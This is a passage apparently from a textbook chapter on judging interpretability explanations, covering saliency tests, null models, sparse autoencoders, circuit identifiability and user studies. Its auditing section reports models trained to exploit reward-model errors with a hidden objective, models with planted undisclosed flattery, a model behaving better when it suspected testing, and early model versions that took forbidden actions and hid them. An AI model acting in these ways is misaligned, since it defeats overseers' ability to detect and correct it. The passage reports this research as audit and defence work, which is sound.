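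Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Suppose the network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the randomised upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, the output doesn't either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs remained correlated with the original ones after the team randomised a layer, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

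That objection is much weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation failed even then. But the failure may depend on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, a correct map and a meaningless one may both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate networks to identify each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

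The randomisation tests can therefore show that a method ignores the network in a particular setting, but they are a poor way to rank methods. They work best alongside stability tests, which detect noise that randomisation tests miss.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 regions contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will produce one.

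*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites cases where heat maps, concept probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction gave plausible results on random networks, including Sutter and colleagues' maps that can match anything. Its own "salmon" is a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because it really does predict sentiment, even though this ability does not come from training.

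The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with its inputs, and $q$ is a question drawn from a distribution $\mu$, such as what the network would output if we set one neuron to zero. $D$ measures the gap between the true answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$ and the explanation's answer $S_e(q)$. Researchers would report the remaining error and the uncertainty of the estimate, and compare the result with null models. The paper exempts exploratory work that looks for hypotheses rather than testing them.

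### A p-value for an explanation

The comparison with null models takes four steps:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Apply the method to the real network and record the result, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Build $B$ null models and apply the whole method to each of them, including any training or search.
4. Count the null results that are at least as good as $T_{\text{obs}}$ and calculate

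$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the bank's engineer trains a probe on the network's activations, and it detects recent job changes with 81% accuracy. She repeats the procedure on 99 networks with random weights, and 4 of the new probes reach at least 81%. The p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real network among the candidates. With 99 null models, if the real network were another draw from the same distribution, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5%. The same reasoning works for any $B$, but the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.01 for 99 null models and about 0.048 for 20.

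Such artefacts can remain even when the null models are fully random, contrary to the claim in *The Dead Salmons*. At a 5% threshold, one meaningless result in twenty still passes, and testing many layers without correction repeats the mistake in the salmon study. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, which gives 0.0042 and requires at least 239 null models. The engineer could instead compare each layer with the best layer of every null model, which controls the error rate with fewer null models.

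### What the null model decides

A p-value answers a question about the particular null model that researchers chose:

| Null model | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed to the result |
| Trained word embeddings, random layers above them | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| Partly trained network | Later training contributed to the result |
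| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the labels |

(An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model assigns to a token before the first layer.)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with 100 null models each. In the first, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT. Random layers can still preserve information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" indicates sentiment by itself. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did better than the null models.

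The third experiment used the activations that place names produced in Pythia-160M to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the null models' embeddings had been random too, the comparison would have attributed information already in the trained embeddings to the trained layers.

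A small p-value is not the probability that the explanation is false, and it does not show that the effect is large. The place-name result in the last layers was about 25 standard deviations above the null models, even though the trained layers had improved only slightly on the embeddings. A small p-value also does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The engineer's probe could detect job changes from activations that have no effect on the credit score.

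A large p-value doesn't prove that there is no effect. BERT's advantage over the random versions grew in its later layers, and a more sensitive test might confirm the advantage.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good descriptions require a trained network. They trained sparse autoencoders on layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions:

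- The model as it was before any training.
- The trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- The trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

They expected the last version to fail, because a word no longer had a consistent representation.

To score a feature, they gave a language model examples of text in which the feature was active and had it describe the feature. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and had it use the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the chance that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

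For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the version with noise for embeddings stayed close to chance. The autoencoders' reconstructions were often similarly accurate too. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly. This fits an earlier result by researchers at Anthropic, who found that such scores did distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

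Other interpretability researchers replied that much of this result comes from the automatic labelling. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well. Different words produce different activations even in a random, untrained network, so an autoencoder can find many such features there.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

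$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained model, this measure rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

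In their January 2026 revision, Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found such features. This narrower conclusion is well supported, because a description can correctly state when a feature is active even if the feature did not come from training. A comparison with random networks therefore has to accompany the score.

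### When several explanations fit

Beating a null model rules out one kind of accidental success, but a rival explanation might beat it too. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence allows only one explanation of the chosen kind, meaning that a single $e$ has the lowest error $L(e)$. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if they can recover it from data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, however precisely we measure the sum.

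*The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, we set the neurons outside it to zero.

| Circuit | Matches the output | Right when we force A to 1 | Right when we force B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

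If we check only the output, all three circuits are perfect. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, which simplicity can't break because the two neurons are interchangeable. Forcing each neuron to 1 rules out both circuits, because each wrongly predicts that changing the other neuron will have no effect. Adding tests can only remove candidates. Here we knew which interventions to try, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the candidates.

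### Thousands of perfect explanations

Separately from their work on resampled circuits, Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits that gave the right answer by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose value always matched the neuron's activation. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

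They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

Larger networks had many more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to four, probably because it had less spare capacity.

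The team also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These networks had a real computation to explain, so the result is less damaging than it sounds.

Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. In another network of the same size, one neuron's activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one input was 1, and lowest when both were 1. The neuron detects "not both inputs are 1" if we call it "on" above −0.003, and "neither input is 1" if we call it "on" only above 0.321. Both readings fit, but it would be simpler to say that the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1. The search allowed only yes-or-no gates, so it counted two partial descriptions of this neuron as competing explanations. Two of the algorithms that matched the same network used the same neurons and differed only in which state of each neuron they named.

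Other differences are real, since many of the circuits contain different neurons. But the circuit search checked only whether a circuit gave the right output by itself. It didn't use the completeness test, which would have rejected circuits that left out a working backup. A network with two binary inputs also provides very little evidence, because it has only four possible input combinations. Larger networks provide far more evidence, but they also allow far more explanations. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

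These results show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only true one. They don't show that mechanistic explanation is impossible, or that every candidate is equally good. In the example with neurons A and B, a researcher who has checked only the output can truthfully report that either neuron is sufficient. This partial explanation remains true after further tests show that the network uses both.

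Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. This comparison is reassuring only if the rival explanations also agree about the results of anything we might want to do to the network. An engineer who believed in the circuit with only neuron A might try to remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting A, but B would still produce it.

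### Predictions that could fail

To separate rival explanations, researchers need to state what each one forbids. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field has relied too heavily on attractive pictures and too little on hypotheses that a result could prove wrong. They show how to strengthen a claim about selective neurons, meaning neurons that respond mainly to one feature:

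| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. |
| Average | If accuracy depends on selectivity, ablating selective neurons should lower it. |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions that run across many neurons, ablating those should do more damage. |

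No experiment could refute the very weak version, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. An experiment could refute the weak version, but random networks may contain selective neurons too, so finding some is not evidence that they matter. The average version predicts the effect of an intervention. The strong version also predicts the size and location of the effect, and what we should see if a rival explanation is right.

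Leavitt and Morcos recall a neuron that seemed to detect the sentiment of a text, but ablating it had minimal effect on the network's ability to judge sentiment. They also note that ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons, because training has already adapted the rest of the network to the neuron's presence. In another study, they therefore penalised selectivity during training. The networks still performed largely as well without it, and some performed better.

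The bank's engineer claims that the 4,017th neuron in the sixth layer responds to recent job changes. To test whether the network uses this neuron to lower applicants' scores, she should predict that ablating it will raise the scores of applicants who recently changed jobs, most of all where the neuron was most active, and leave other scores about the same. She should also test randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, and a direction across many neurons that might carry the same information. If ablating the neuron changes nothing, she has refuted the claim that the score depends on that neuron alone, but it may still be one of several that can lower the score. To test that, she would have to ablate the suspected backups along with it.

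## Usefulness

An explanation is useful for a task if people or tools do the task better with it than without it. Suppose the bank's loan officers see the network's recommendation for each applicant and then decide for themselves. If they decide correctly in 74% of cases with the recommendation alone and in 77% with an explanation added, the explanation is worth 3 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define this gain for decisions in general:

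$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[u(a_1, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(a_0, s)\big]$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the decisions people make with and without the explanation, and $s$ is the fact the decision depends on, such as whether the applicant would repay. The function $u$ gives the value of each decision in each case, so the bank can count a bad loan as costlier than a lost customer. The officers without the explanation must still see the network's recommendation, because otherwise the comparison would credit the explanation with improvements that came from the network's accuracy.

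Researchers have often measured something easier than whether explanations help people make decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that earlier experiments had focused more on interpretability, trust, preferences and satisfaction than on decisions. When Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested several explanation methods in 2020, people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Trust is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a user who trusts every recommendation will follow the wrong ones too.

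In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues separate the criteria for a good explanation, such as being easy to understand, from outcomes, such as finding bugs or making better decisions. They also point out that how much each criterion matters depends on the task. An engineer looking for a fault may need a highly faithful explanation, while someone making a quick decision may accept a shorter, less faithful one.

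### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations into three levels, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task or part of it | Loan officers review applications |
| Human-grounded | People in general | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the network's output |
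| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal substitute | A program measures an explanation's length |

Only the first level measures the gain the bank cares about. Infidelity, ROAR and the Lipschitz measure of stability belong to the last level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when tests on people have already validated the kind of model or explanation in question. It may also suit a method that isn't mature yet, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

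"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" poses the open question of which simpler tests predict success in which real applications. To find out, it proposes a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Filling each cell would take an experiment in a real application. For application-grounded tests, it also recommends a demanding baseline, the amount of help an explanation written by another person would give.

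### How many papers test their explanations on people

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) validated their methods with people. The paper it covers, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as 128.

Suh and colleagues searched a database for papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They then narrowed the results to 253 papers whose title or abstract also included a term such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". When they read these papers, they found that 128 included a test on people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

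The 0.7% figure therefore depends on the assumption that none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything on people. That is unlikely. The second search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but it did not include "study", so it could miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 60 participants".

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure from 0.7% to only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated methods with users, and a smaller survey in which 8 of 25 did. Those samples are more selective, but they suggest that 0.7% is much too low. A better-supported finding is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers the team read had no test with users, even though the way their titles or abstracts mentioned people suggested one.

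Many of the tests that did exist were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable.

### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability, a common human-grounded test, measures whether people can predict a model's output better with an explanation than without it. This use of the word is looser than Lipton's, since people may predict the output without working through the calculations. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one.

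An explanation can give away the model's answer. If a heat map of a film review highlights only "awful", people can guess that the model called the review negative without learning how it treats other reviews. In their forward simulation test, Hase and Bansal therefore let people study explanations of some inputs, then asked them to predict the model's output on new inputs without explanations. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables of data, and a method that compares inputs with typical examples helped with counterfactual simulation.

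People can also get better at predicting a model without making better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models had either two inputs or eight, and their weights were either visible or hidden, but they were otherwise functionally identical.

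Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. Those who could see a model's weights were also less able to notice and correct the large mistakes it made on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Liao and colleagues cite another study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that simulation tests have limited power to predict success in real tasks. A loan officer needs to know whether the network is right about an applicant, and predicting its recommendation doesn't tell her that, since she can already see the recommendation. Simulatability matters more to an auditor, whose real task may be to predict how the network will treat applicants it has not yet seen.

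### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A loan officer relies on the network appropriately if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy can hide a change in either. Suppose the network advises her on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them:

| | Recommendation alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
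| Wrong advice she rejects | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

An explanation may leave a user's overall accuracy unchanged but halve the number of the network's errors she catches. If the errors she now misses are the serious ones, the explanation has made her decisions worse.

Experiments suggest that fluent explanations can make people less likely to catch a model's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. *SmarterArticles' When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a language model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, compared with 37.5% when it gave only its confidence in the answer. Cohen and colleagues warned of a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p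 = 0.055), and they concluded that no single kind works best for every task.

The user's expertise also matters. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI system even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

The newest large synthesis is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions and expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, which is approximately

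$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanation} - \text{mean accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy between people}}$$

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
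| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 amounts to less than one point. The last two rows suggest that even this is an overestimate, since the better studies found a smaller effect that could be zero. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

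Explanations can help a great deal in particular settings even when their average benefit is small. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), heat maps improved the performance of factory workers checking electronic products by 7.7 percentage points, and that of radiologists looking for lung lesions by 4.7, compared with the AI's prediction alone. By contrast, AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which LIME, SHAP and a third method gave professional fraud analysts no improvement over the prediction alone.

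One possible reason for the difference is that a factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect, while a fraud analyst who learns that the time of day raised a score can't use that to check for fraud. Guo and colleagues warn against generalizing from this, because information can help even if it doesn't verify any single decision. For example, if the officer is told that the network is often wrong about self-employed applicants, she knows when to rely on her own judgement.

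Haag's meta-analysis measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether explanations save time or help people learn in the long term. It also excludes studies in which people had to predict the model's output.

### The most an explanation could add

When an explanation doesn't help, the problem may be the explanation, the reader or the task. Guo and colleagues separate these by comparing people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often every combination of evidence and outcome occurs and always makes the best decision. The ideal reasoner's average result is $R_\varnothing$ without any evidence about the individual case and $R_X$ with the full input. The difference, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain from using the input.

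Adding an explanation to the input and prediction provably doesn't improve an ideal reasoner's result. The explanation is calculated from the input and prediction, so it contains nothing that the reasoner couldn't already use. Explanations of this kind can help only people who would otherwise miss something in the evidence.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using data from real chest X-rays and patient records, they estimate that the input raises the ideal reasoner's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what it could achieve without the input. This is the most an explanation could add, so if the figure were close to zero, there would be little point in testing explanations on doctors.

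To account for what people already know, let $R_A$ be the result of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. The difference $R_X - R_A$ is the value of the evidence that those decisions don't reflect. A pilot study can estimate this difference before anyone builds an explanation.

Guo and colleagues applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But random heat maps raised it by 7 points, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the improvement therefore had little to do with how the network reached its prediction. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to follow a network that was better at the task than they were.

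In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The analysis found that most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that was not already reflected in people's own decisions, which helps explain this result.

The theorem about the ideal reasoner applies when the reader is uncertain about the case, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. An engineer may instead be uncertain about the model. Networks with the same outputs can differ internally, so an explanation drawn from internal activations can contain evidence that the input and output don't.

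### Finding faults nobody has named

Engineers have to notice what is wrong with a model before they can repair it. In the pneumonia example, anyone who suspects the network relies on the printed label can cover the label and run the network again. An explanation is more valuable if it reveals the problem to someone who had never thought of the label.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help users detect that a network relies on a misleading signal. They planted such signals in the training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. Heat maps, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training images were ineffective when the user did not already know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur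 in the background. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a planted signal that the network didn't use.

Even a faithful heat map may not be enough. If it highlights a blurred background, an engineer can see which part of the image affects the output, but not whether the network responds to the colour, the objects or the blur. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a solution, because their features come with descriptions and cover many possibilities without anyone having to think of them in advance.

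### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Several studies in 2025 compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on measurable tasks, and the simpler tools usually did better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect properties of text from a language model's activations. Some classifiers used autoencoder features, while others applied ordinary methods such as logistic regression directly to the activations. The team tried more than 100 data sets under conditions that might favour autoencoders, including very few examples, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels and test data unlike the training data.

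Autoencoder features outperformed ordinary methods on some data sets, but with so many data sets, some of those results could be luck. To account for this, the team picked the method that did best on separate validation data for each data set, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the autoencoders included. Adding the autoencoders brought no consistent improvement. The team also used autoencoders to find faulty labels and misleading patterns in data, but then got similar results with simple baselines.

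Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure with autoencoders in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests phrased differently from those in the training data. A linear probe on the activations did this almost perfectly. Probes on a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did worse on unfamiliar requests, and a single feature did not fit even the training data well. Training autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

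Autoencoders were also not competitive in *AxBench* (2025), where Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods for making a model's text express a chosen concept and for detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for the first task. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

*SAEBench* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Designs that scored better on the usual technical measures, such as how well they reconstruct activations from few features, were not reliably better in practice. One design scored slightly worse on those measures but was much better at separating concepts from one another, so a researcher who used only the technical measures would have passed it over.

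Most of these comparisons gave every method labelled examples of what to find, which favours probes. Autoencoders are more likely to help when nobody can supply the labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it learned to rely heavily on gender. A person could then pick out the autoencoder features related to gender and switch them off, without any examples of male nurses or female professors. This greatly improved accuracy on balanced data.

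However, a simpler technique based on deleting words from the text also performs well on this task. The example shows how an autoencoder could be useful without labels, but it would take a harder version of the task to show that an autoencoder can do things that simpler tools can't.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Auditors look for unwanted behaviour in a model without knowing in advance what it is. Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scores its answers during training. For example, the model learned from documents that the program gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added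 chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited supposed errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific habits.

Four teams then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

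This is a success for a set of tools that included interpretability, but it does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The unsuccessful team had neither the autoencoders nor the training data, which contained documents about the errors the model exploited. A clean test would give two groups of teams the same access to the data and only one group the autoencoders, with enough teams to rule out luck.

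In a small experiment, Guo and colleagues trained two networks, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data that did not, and asked a language model acting as an auditor to tell which was which. Three autoencoder features contained nearly all the available evidence, but showing them to the auditor improved its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and showing it five improved its accuracy by 4. Because the auditor was a language model, the result is weak evidence about how human auditors would do.

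*AuditBench* (2026) found the same kind of gap on a larger scale. It consists of 56 language models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, which the models do not disclose when asked. An automated investigator tried to identify each behaviour using different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator. Interpretability tools could help, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model and collected its replies.

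Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so what interpretability finds in released models also matters. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases. This gave evidence that the suspicion affected its behaviour, which researchers had not got from reading the transcripts alone.

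Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes episodes in which early versions of the model took forbidden actions and covered them up. In some of these episodes, features linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active, even when the model's written reasoning left its purpose unclear. Auditors would want this kind of information from interpretability. To measure its usefulness, we would also need to know how often the same features are active in innocent episodes, and how many cover-ups auditors would have missed by reading the transcripts alone.

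### Judging interpretability by measurable tasks

After the disappointing results with autoencoders, Nanda and colleagues proposed a different way to choose research projects. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they recommend starting from a concrete goal for making AI safer and choosing a measurable task that stands in for it. They advise trying the simplest methods first, even if that is just prompting, and moving to more complicated ones only if those fail. They still allow exploratory work, as long as it has a time limit and is later tested on a task.

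To compare methods for detecting deception, for instance, a researcher might build a set of conversations in which a model is known to lie and measure how many lies each method catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. If asking another model to read the conversations works as well as using a sparse autoencoder, there is not yet a reason to use the autoencoder for this task. The advantage of this proposal is that a method can fail the test, whereas producing an attractive circuit diagram involves no comparable test.

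But the choice of task then matters a great deal, and Guo and colleagues object that such proposals don't adequately specify how to choose a task or interpret the results. If a method raises accuracy by 2 points, we can't tell whether that is impressive without knowing whether the largest possible gain was 3 points or 30. Their calculation of the best possible result would help, but it requires labelled data and a known right answer, which are hardest to obtain for the subtle faults that auditors worry about most.

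An explanation can also be useful without being true. Random heat maps helped people spot fake hotel reviews, and Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system helped its users by highlighting punctuation whenever the model was wrong. Nanda and colleagues could accept this, since a false explanation can still be used to catch lies. But if people benefit from random highlighting only because it makes them follow an accurate network, the same highlighting will hurt them once the network becomes inaccurate. A task-based test therefore has to include the conditions under which people will use the tool, some of which don't exist yet when researchers run the test.

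Others object that understanding may become useful only later. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn by arguing that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully. He cited progress in finding simpler, more faithful circuits. Research of this kind has produced useful tools before. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to understand what a network's intermediate layers represent, and the probes later beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

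That history is a good reason to fund some research without an immediate use. It doesn't help us choose which research, because people can promise that any method will be useful later, including those that will never work. Probes were also easy to try, and easy to compare with alternatives once there was a task for them. Supporters of a more ambitious method could say in advance which task it should eventually do better than a probe or a prompt, and roughly how much of a network they would need to understand first.

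## Which criteria are necessary, and for what purpose

No single criterion is enough to judge an explanation, since even a constant heat map is stable and random highlighting can be useful. Researchers have therefore proposed schemes that combine several criteria. These schemes measure many of the same properties, but researchers disagree about which criteria are essential.

### Many names for a few criteria

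*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About a third of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method evaluated it only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked right. Nauta and colleagues argued that interpretability is not simply either present or absent, and they divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties.

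Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Consistency requires the same explanation for identical inputs, continuity requires similar explanations for similar inputs, and contrastivity requires different explanations for different outcomes. Compactness concerns the explanation's length, and covariate complexity concerns how complicated its terms are. Composition is how the explanation is presented, confidence is whether it includes a measure of certainty, and context is how well it suits the user's needs. Coherence, which is close to plausibility, is whether the explanation agrees with what people already believe, and controllability is whether they can interact with it.

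*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the formulas behind such properties and reduces the twelve to four: faithfulness, robustness, compactness and homogeneity. It finds that the same property may be called robustness in one paper and stability or even fidelity in another. The list is shorter partly because the paper considers only properties that a program can calculate.

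Homogeneity means that an explanation method works equally well for different groups. Suppose the bank's explanations are right for 95% of applicants with long credit histories but only 70% of recent immigrants, who make up the remaining tenth of applicants. The explanations are then right for 92.5% of applicants overall, and this average doesn't show the gap between the two groups.

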